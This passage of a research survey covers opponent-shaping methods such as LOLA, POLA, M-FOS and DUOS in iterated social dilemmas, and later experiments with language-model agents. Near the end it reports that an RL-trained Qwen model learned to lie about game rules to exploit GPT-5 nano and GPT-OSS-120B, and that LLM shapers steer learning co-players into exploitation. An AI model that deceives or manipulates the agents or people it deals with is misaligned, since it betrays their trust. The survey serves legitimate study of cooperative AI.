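To test whether a LOLA agent can itself be steered, Foerster and colleagues built a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its co-player uses LOLA and takes the gradient through that learning step. Against a LOLA agent it averaged −1.17, worse than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA earned there. A naive learner did better by switching to LOLA, whether it faced another naive learner or a LOLA agent. The test covered only one game and one kind of exploiter, and they warned that an adversary using global search instead of following gradients might still find a way to exploit LOLA.

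### Flaws and repairs

A LOLA agent treats its co-player as a naive learner, which is wrong when the co-player is also a LOLA agent. Each then acts as if the other will yield. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) showed how much both agents can lose as a result in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if both go straight, each loses 100. LOLA agents learned to go straight to make the other driver swerve. This worked against naive learners, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, while two naive learners averaged about zero.

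One remedy would be to use ever higher orders of LOLA, each of which assumes a co-player one order lower. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) proved that if this sequence converges, the two agents' assumptions about each other become correct. But it doesn't always converge, and each order requires higher derivatives. Their method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), instead trains neural networks to output both agents' learning steps, and penalises the networks when either step is not the right one given the other.

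COLA worked over a wider range of learning rates than LOLA. In the IPD it reached a nearly optimal total payoff, but it didn't find tit-for-tat. LOLA can also move away from points where learning should settle. Researchers commonly blamed its mistaken assumption about the co-player, but Willi and colleagues refuted this explanation by showing that COLA, which removes the assumption, can also move away from these points.

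Another flaw is that LOLA's updates depend on how a policy is parameterised. Many different settings of a neural network's parameters produce the same behaviour, and a gradient step of a given size can change behaviour a lot or hardly at all. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) took two networks with different parameters but identical behaviour, and found that they behaved very differently after a single LOLA step. Even in the simplest IPD, where five numbers describe a policy, re-encoding those numbers stopped LOLA from ever finding tit-for-tat.

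Their alternative, proximal LOLA (POLA), measures the size of a step by how much it changes behaviour. Agent 1 chooses the new policy π₁′ that maximises

V₁(π₁′, π₂′) − β · D(π₁, π₁′),

where D measures how far the probabilities of its actions move, β sets the penalty for moving them, and π₂′ is the policy that the co-player would adopt in response by following a similar rule. In this ideal form, policies that behave alike stay alike after the update, provided that the maximum is unique. Finding the maximum exactly is usually impractical, so the working versions approximate it with many small gradient steps.

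In an IPD where the agents' networks remembered the whole game, Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA agents often learned to always defect, while POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and defected against a constant defector. In the Coin Game, LOLA agents soon fell into defection and POLA agents came close to the highest cooperative score. Zhao and colleagues caution that their LOLA results in this game aren't directly comparable with the original ones. POLA's main drawback is that it needs many simulated games for each update. It also keeps LOLA's inconsistency between two agents, and COLA keeps LOLA's sensitivity to parameters.

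All these methods originated in two-player games. Song and colleagues found that LOLA and another shaping method did worse than their own reputation-based agents in a donation game with ten agents.

### Shaping over many episodes

LOLA looks only a step or so ahead and needs derivatives through the co-player's update. Lu and colleagues' Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) avoids both limits by treating the whole course of the co-player's learning as a game. In each move of this larger game, the M-FOS agent chooses a policy and uses it to play a full episode of the original game. The co-player then updates its own policy by whatever learning rule it uses, and the M-FOS agent chooses again. After 100 moves in the IPD, ordinary reinforcement learning or another general search method adjusts the M-FOS agent to raise its total reward. The agent can therefore learn to give up reward early if this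 leads the co-player to behave in ways that earn the agent more later.

Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner averaged −2.14, which is less than the learner would have got by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. The learner adjusted too gradually to keep up. When Lu and colleagues let the co-player see M-FOS's next policy and compute the best reply to it, M-FOS settled on something close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged −0.71.

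Results with M-FOS also confirmed the warning about global search. When a gradient-based algorithm trained M-FOS against LOLA, both agents got about −1, the payoff for mutual cooperation. When a genetic algorithm trained it instead, which tries many random variations and keeps the best, M-FOS got −0.73 and LOLA got −2.09. The earlier test had therefore shown only that one kind of exploiter fails.

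Two M-FOS agents cooperated, averaging a reward of −1.01 and playing roughly tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. Without such a schedule, two M-FOS agents are in the same position as two naive learners, but in a larger game.

### Why extortion can turn into cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation, based on experiments with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, for why agents trained to manipulate each other end up cooperating. An agent that can see its co-player learning will learn to extort a naive learner, even if it starts out as a pure defector, because extortion earns more reward than mutual defection. But an extortioner has to reward cooperation, or no co-player would learn to cooperate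 with it. When two extortioners meet, neither gives in as a naive learner would, and each gives the other a reason to cooperate more. In the experiments, further training turned their extortion into cooperation.

Both stages are necessary. A group made up only of learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection, because none of them observed a naive learner responding to incentives. In a mixed group, playing against naive learners moved the agents from defection towards extortion, and playing against one another then moved them towards cooperation. This also explains why the M-FOS training schedule worked.

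Meulemans and colleagues tested the explanation on LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the co-player's current policy. If it simulates only a few learning steps, this learner still resembles the real co-player, so the agent in effect trains against both a naive learner and another extortioner. If it simulates many steps, the resemblance disappears and only the incentive to extort remains. As the explanation predicts, LOLA agents cooperated with few steps and got low rewards with many. An agent trained with 20 steps extorted a new naive learner, so the low rewards didn't come from unconditional defection. Adding back a term for the co-player's current policy improved the results.

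The same paper introduces COALA-PG, a training method for agents whose memory spans many episodes. Naive learners usually update on a batch of games played in parallel, so one move by the agent can affect all the games that follow. The method gives each move credit for its share of these later effects. In mixed groups playing the IPD, COALA-PG agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, whereas the same networks trained with the M-FOS rule defected. In CleanUp-Lite, the two-player game of river cleaning and apple picking, COALA-PG agents zapped each other less and shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained by the other methods. They got naive learners to do most of the cleaning, but those learners still earned more than naive learners paired with the other agents.

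### Cooperation from ordinary training

Meulemans and colleagues still had to divide their agents into naive learners and learning-aware ones. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that one kind of agent can fill both roles. They trained networks with memory on 100-round IPD games. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Nobody told the agents which kind of co-player they faced.

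The agents learned to cooperate with each other when trained with A2C, a standard algorithm that treats other agents as part of the environment. They also learned to cooperate with a new method, in which the agent learns to predict the course of the game and uses its predictions to choose moves. Both kinds of agent ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies from the mix of co-players, or kept the mix but revealed the co-player's identity at the start of each game.

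To find out why, the researchers reproduced the process in stages. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its opponent's strategy during the game and play the best reply. It could then adapt quickly within a single game, even though its parameters no longer changed. Next, they trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two of these extorting agents trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, as in the earlier work.

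Agents in the mixed group have to adapt during play because they don't know whom they are facing. Adapting makes them vulnerable to extortion, which gives other agents an incentive to offer conditional cooperation. An agent that knows its co-player's identity from the start doesn't need to adapt, so this process doesn't start.

The last stage was less reliable with A2C, where some pairs of extortioners returned to defection as training continued. Weis and colleagues also used only the IPD, in which cooperating is a single move. The CleanUp-Lite results are better evidence that shaping can work when agents must also learn how to cooperate, though those agents needed a special training rule.

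### Do agents need to see inside each other?

Later shaping methods need less of the inside information that Clifton wanted agents to be able to verify:

| Method | What the agent uses about its co-player |
|---|---|
| LOLA and COLA | Network parameters, payoffs and learning rule |
| LOLA and POLA with an inferred co-player | Observed moves, payoffs and learning rule |
| M-FOS | The co-player's policy in the IPD, its rewards in the Coin Game |
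| COALA-PG and the agents of Weis and colleagues | The history of play |

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a method can avoid derivatives and still depend on information that a real co-player might hide. The entry for M-FOS follows that paper.

In the Coin Game, LOLA agents cooperated much less when they had to infer the co-player's policy, but POLA agents cooperated only slightly less. This suggests that much of LOLA's drop in cooperation came from its sensitivity to parameters, which an observer can't recover from behaviour, rather than from a lack of information about how the co-player would act.

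The methods in the last row avoid the verification problem. Their designers no longer need access to the real co-player, but they must choose training partners that resemble it. An agent that relies on the history of play can't check a promise before the first move or detect that a co-player plans to defect once the stakes are high enough. Access to a co-player's inner workings would matter most in these cases.

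*Towards cooperation in learning games*, a follow-up from Clifton's institute, describes "learning tit-for-tat", in which agents agree on a way of learning that maximises a welfare function. Each agent infers from incomplete observations whether the other is keeping to the agreement, and punishes it if it isn't. In two sequential social dilemmas, these agents cooperated with each other and avoided being exploited by learners that defected.

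Revealing identities destroyed cooperation in the experiment by Weis and colleagues, but this is weak evidence that transparency is harmful, because the agents received very little information about each other. They saw the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy, but when the co-player was another learning agent, they saw only a label identifying it as one. An agent could not tell from the label whether its co-player would reciprocate, so the experiment does not show what agents would do if they could read each other's policies.

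## Do these agents cooperate with strangers without being exploited?

Most of the cooperation described so far took place between copies of one agent or between agents that had trained together, which is weak evidence of how they would treat a stranger. Agents that train together can settle on any shared habit, and neither has to deal with a partner that learned a different one. Self-play also can't reveal whether an agent is easy to exploit, because a copy of an overly cooperative agent is just as willing to cooperate. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coin Game tournament, unconditional cooperators did better against their own copies than any other strategy did against its own, but they also lost the most to selfish agents.

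Three other tests are more informative. In cross-play, an agent meets agents that trained separately, which shows whether its cooperation depends on having trained with its partners. Playing against an agent that always defects shows how much it loses to the simplest form of exploitation. In the hardest test, researchers freeze the agent and train a new co-player to earn as much as possible against it. An agent that retaliates only after three defections in a row would do well against a constant defector, but a trained co-player could learn to exploit it by repeatedly defecting twice and then cooperating once. Even this test can miss a weakness if the search for an exploit is poor. A genetic algorithm managed to exploit LOLA where a gradient-based method failed.

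### Cooperators with different ideas of fairness

Cross-play can fail even when both agents are built to cooperate. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, a follow-up with Clifton among the authors, studied this problem in two new games. The simpler one is a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers:

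| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Nobody gains by failing to meet, so this isn't a social dilemma. The players only have to choose between two good outcomes, but the best choice depends on the welfare function. Bach maximizes utilitarian welfare, with a total payoff of 5 instead of 4. Stravinsky maximizes egalitarian welfare. A fair coin toss between them maximizes Nash welfare, because the average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone.

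The other game is a variant of the Coin Game that does include a temptation to defect. Two coins appear at a time. The players can collect the "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and one of them gets more from it. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement coin". The players get the highest total by always taking the cooperation coin, but the split is more equal if the disadvantaged player occasionally takes a disagreement coin.

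The researchers trained agents with LOLA and with a version of amTFT that can maximise any welfare function. In the ordinary IPD and Coin Game, where only one outcome looks cooperative, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two new games, cross-play scores fell slightly when both agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but in Bach or Stravinsky, LOLA agents from different training runs learned to choose different concerts and so failed to meet.

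Stastny and colleagues give exact cross-play scores for amTFT in the modified Coin Game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the pair reached the best outcome under one of two welfare functions. One of these functions, the inequality-averse one, is total reward minus a penalty for unequal rewards.

| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts utilitarian | Player 2 accepts inequality-averse | Player 2 accepts both |
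|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequality-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian player 1 and an inequality-averse player 2 scored only 0.12, but the same two rules scored 0.92 with the roles reversed. This is probably because a conflict arises only when the player who gets less from the cooperation coin is the one who expects compensation. The utilitarian agent treats taking a disagreement coin as defection and punishes it. The punishment is severe because this version of amTFT minimises the co-player's reward instead of just playing selfishly.

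The last row and column show the proposed remedy, an agent that has a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If the co-player's moves fit another function in the set, the agent chooses again from the set. It punishes only moves that fit none of the functions. Making player 2 flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making player 1 flexible raised it to 0.91. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common.

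But a stubborn partner can exploit this flexibility, because an agent that accepts both functions will end up following whichever one its partner insists on. Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can fully avoid this. Suppose player 1 normally agrees on Bach, which gives player 2 a payoff of 1. If player 1 gives in whenever player 2 insists on Stravinsky, player 2 gets a payoff of 2 by insisting, and Bach is no longer an equilibrium. To keep insisting unprofitable, player 1 can give in at most half the times that player 2 insists. When player 1 refuses, the two fail to meet and both get nothing.

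These experiments probably understate the difficulty. The researchers discarded some training runs in which agents learned the wrong outcome or didn't learn to collect coins. They also assumed each agent knew the other's rewards, so an agent couldn't get a better deal by lying about its own.

### A tournament of shaping methods

Lee and colleagues ran a broader cross-play test in November 2026, with tournaments in the IPD, matching pennies, Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Coin Game. Their entry, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), learns a rule for updating an agent's strategy. In the games with two moves, the rule is a small neural network that takes a record of each 20-round match as input, including how often each situation arose, what the co-player did in it and what the agent earned. The network then adjusts the agent's probability of choosing each move in each situation.

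The researchers trained this network over simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, rewarding it for what the agent earned over the whole lifetime. The co-players were naive learners, fixed strategies and copies of DUOS, and the researchers later added agents trained to exploit DUOS. In the tournaments the network no longer changed, and the agent began each lifetime with a random policy. The agent never had access to its co-player's parameters, policy or rewards.

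In this version of the IPD, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. After 50 matches between DUOS and a naive learner, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS's final policy in place from the start, the learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation came from the way DUOS changed its behaviour over time.

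Two copies of DUOS, by contrast, reached 99.8% mutual cooperation in their final rounds, and versions from separate training runs did about as well with each other. The training favoured this result because it credited each copy with the average reward of both.

The table compares DUOS with variants of LOLA and M-FOS in the IPD. The first three columns give rewards per round, averaged over whole lifetimes. The last column gives self-play scores on a scale where the worst tournament entrant gets 0 and the best gets 1.

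| Agent | Against a naive learner | What the naive learner got | Average in cross-play | Self-play score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | 2.18 | 1.000 |
| LOLA, inferring the co-player's policy | 2.90 | 2.60 | 1.96 | 0.428 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 | 1.91 | 0.005 |
| M-FOS, seeing only past moves | 3.13 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 0.000 |
| M-FOS, trained partly in self-play | not entered | not entered | not entered | 1.028 |
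| Naive learner | – | – | 1.64 | 0.031 |

M-FOS again needed its mixed training schedule, since agents trained only against naive learners almost always defected against their own copies.

Agents with methods for steering others into cooperation mostly failed to cooperate with agents that used different methods, and cross-play scores were much lower than the best self-play scores. DUOS had the highest cross-play average, 2.18, but without its large gains from the naive learner, that average falls to 1.93, which is closer to mutual defection than to mutual cooperation. The best result between two shaping methods was when DUOS played LOLA, with DUOS scoring 2.58 and LOLA 2.76. M-FOS and its variant that saw only past moves each scored about 1.05 when they played each other.

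The results are also relevant to Clifton's question about agents of unequal ability. Like COALA-PG, DUOS cooperated with its equals and exploited naive learners. The learners earned 0.90 against DUOS, less than the 1 they could have guaranteed by always defecting. DUOS earned slightly more than M-FOS even though only M-FOS could read the learners' policies, so hiding those policies wouldn't have protected the learners. The tournament doesn't show what would happen if the agents could inspect each other, which is the case Clifton asked about.

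### Does training against exploiters help?

To measure exploitability, Lee and colleagues trained a new exploiter against each finished agent and compared the exploiter's reward with that of a standard strategy. They gave the exploiter access to DUOS's current policy and trained it with evolutionary search, which made the test tougher than one with a gradient-based learner.

Including exploiters in DUOS's training cut its exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144 in matching pennies, a purely competitive game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In the IPD, it fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, a difference that could easily be due to chance with five training runs. DUOS was already fairly hard to exploit there, since the exploiter earned only about 0.1 points per round more than tit-for-tat did. But the experiment gives little reason to think that such training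 makes agents harder to exploit in social dilemmas.

Being hard to exploit can also lower an agent's score. In this tournament's version of Chicken, driving straight at a swerving opponent earns 4 and leaves the opponent with 1; if they crash, both earn nothing. DUOS agents trained on Chicken learned to swerve when M-FOS drove straight, and earned 0.98 per round against it. Agents using the rule learned in the IPD refused to give way and earned 0.11. The agents that gave way were far more exploitable, at 0.885 compared with 0.020, but had the higher average score in the tournament. Stastny and colleagues described the same trade-off.

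DUOS failed at shaping in the Coin Game, the only one of the five games in which agents must learn how to cooperate. Lee and colleagues used a simpler rule there, which could only keep an ordinary learning step at full size, shrink it or reverse it. The network learned to leave the step almost unchanged, so DUOS became an ordinary learner and finished third of five.

### How language models behave before and after ordinary training

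Language models can fall into always defecting, as networks that start untrained do, despite the habits they absorb from human writing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired six models with one another in four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. In single rounds, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time, and pairs achieved on average only 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. Repeating the game with the same partner raised this to 59%. When partners changed every round, the figure was 32% if models could see a new partner's recent record, and 23% if they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners. None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026, but the results show that cooperation with a familiar partner may not carry over to strangers.

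Ordinary reinforcement learning makes language models less cooperative. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used it to train open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on three repeated games. One was the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) with its name removed and its moves relabelled A and B. In another, players divided items, knowing how much each item was worth to each player. All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games, including those that had cooperated more at first.

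In the third game, Trust-and-Split, each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange one message each and then say how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, they get half each. Two honest players who give all the coins to the one with the winning hand average 50 points each per round, while two who always demand everything average 27.5. A player that demands everything from an honest partner averages 52.5 and leaves the partner with 25. A player that lies about its hand can average up to 55 and leave the partner with nothing.

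When two copies of a model trained together, they told the truth about their hands and then both demanded all the coins. When Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a frozen GPT-5 nano, the Qwen model learned to lie about which hand beats which, and GPT-5 nano accepted the lies. The same kind of training also produced agents that exploited GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. In the example the paper shows, GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and didn't consider that its partner might be lying. Its greater general ability didn't protect it from a smaller model that could keep learning while GPT-OSS-120B stayed fixed. Both exploited models were set to low reasoning effort, and the GPT-5 nano result comes from a single training run.

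### Training language models to reciprocate

LOLA's second derivatives make it impractical for large language models. Piche and colleagues instead used Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that only changes how much credit each move receives in training. Ordinary training makes a move more likely in proportion to its advantage, meaning how much better the agent's later rewards were than the average in comparable games. For agent 1's move at time t, Advantage Alignment replaces this advantage, A₁(t), with

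A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · S, where S = Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over all earlier moves k.

S measures whether the game has gone better or worse than usual for agent 1 so far, with recent moves counting most. A₂(t) measures whether the current round is good or bad for the co-player. Their product is positive when agent 1 returns good treatment or punishes bad treatment, and negative when it does the reverse. β sets how much reciprocity counts, and γ is the discount factor.

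Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and agent 1 makes a move that loses it 1 point and gives the co-player 2. If the previous round went 2 points better than usual for agent 1, the added term is 0.9 × 2 × (0.9 × 2) = 3.24, so the move's total credit is 2.24 and training makes it more likely. If the previous round went 2 points worse, the total is −4.24 and training makes the move less likely. When β was zero, which leaves only ordinary training, the models again became greedy. If β is too large, agents can increase the added term by making moves that are bad for both players.

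The trained models played tit-for-tat in the IPD. They cooperated with copies of themselves and with players that always cooperated, and lost little more than the first round to players that always defected. In the game with public values, they achieved about 86% of the gains from full cooperation. Their strategy there was closer to grim trigger, since one defection could end cooperation for good. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with separately trained cooperators and almost always defected against separately trained defectors.

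Piche and colleagues then froze an Advantage Alignment agent in Trust-and-Split and trained a new model against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The new model learned to cooperate, because against tit-for-tat a greedy demand gains 2.5 points now but loses 25 in the next round. The large loss also makes Trust-and-Split an easier test than the IPD, where the gain and the loss are much closer in size. The new model's training was also gradient-based, so a broader search might still find a weakness in the frozen agent.

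Training was less reliable than these results suggest. In Trust-and-Split, two of eight runs ended in constant defection. Lee and colleagues tried six times to reproduce the original Advantage Alignment result for small networks in the IPD, for which no code was available, and failed each time. They left the method out of their tournament, so the tournament doesn't compare it with the other shaping methods.

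The method also leaves part of the private information problem unsolved. A₂(t) depends on the co-player's rewards, so the designer must know them during training, although the finished agent needs only the history of play. The designer knows these rewards when a model trains against its own copies and earlier versions, but a real partner may want something different. Trust-and-Split also reveals both hands after every round, so an agent can catch a lie and punish it. A negotiator who misstates what a deal is worth may never have to reveal the truth, and a tit-for-tat agent can't punish a lie it doesn't detect.

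### Steering a language model that is still learning

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts the M-FOS approach to language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, gives the shaping agent a prompt with the latest moves and a running count of past outcomes. The co-player updates its parameters after every 20-round episode, and the shaper updates after every five episodes. Both agents are copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters.

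Two naive learners ended in mutual defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and got 1 point each per round. A shaper got 3.96, while its co-player got 0.10. The shaper cooperated just often enough to keep the co-player cooperating, then slowly cooperated less. Results were similar whether the co-player started out more cooperative or less cooperative, but the researchers trained a new shaper for each case, so this wasn't cross-play with strangers. Giving a naive learner a longer record of the game wasn't enough to produce the same exploitation.

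The same method could also help both players. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled for hares, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper, both players hunted stags and got 3.96. In a modified IPD that raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation enough to make it the shaper's best outcome, the co-player learned to cooperate and got 2.86.

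In both cases, cooperation already gave the shaper its highest reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs (the utilitarian welfare function). The shaper then gained by cooperating even with a defector, and in equilibrium the co-player exploited it.
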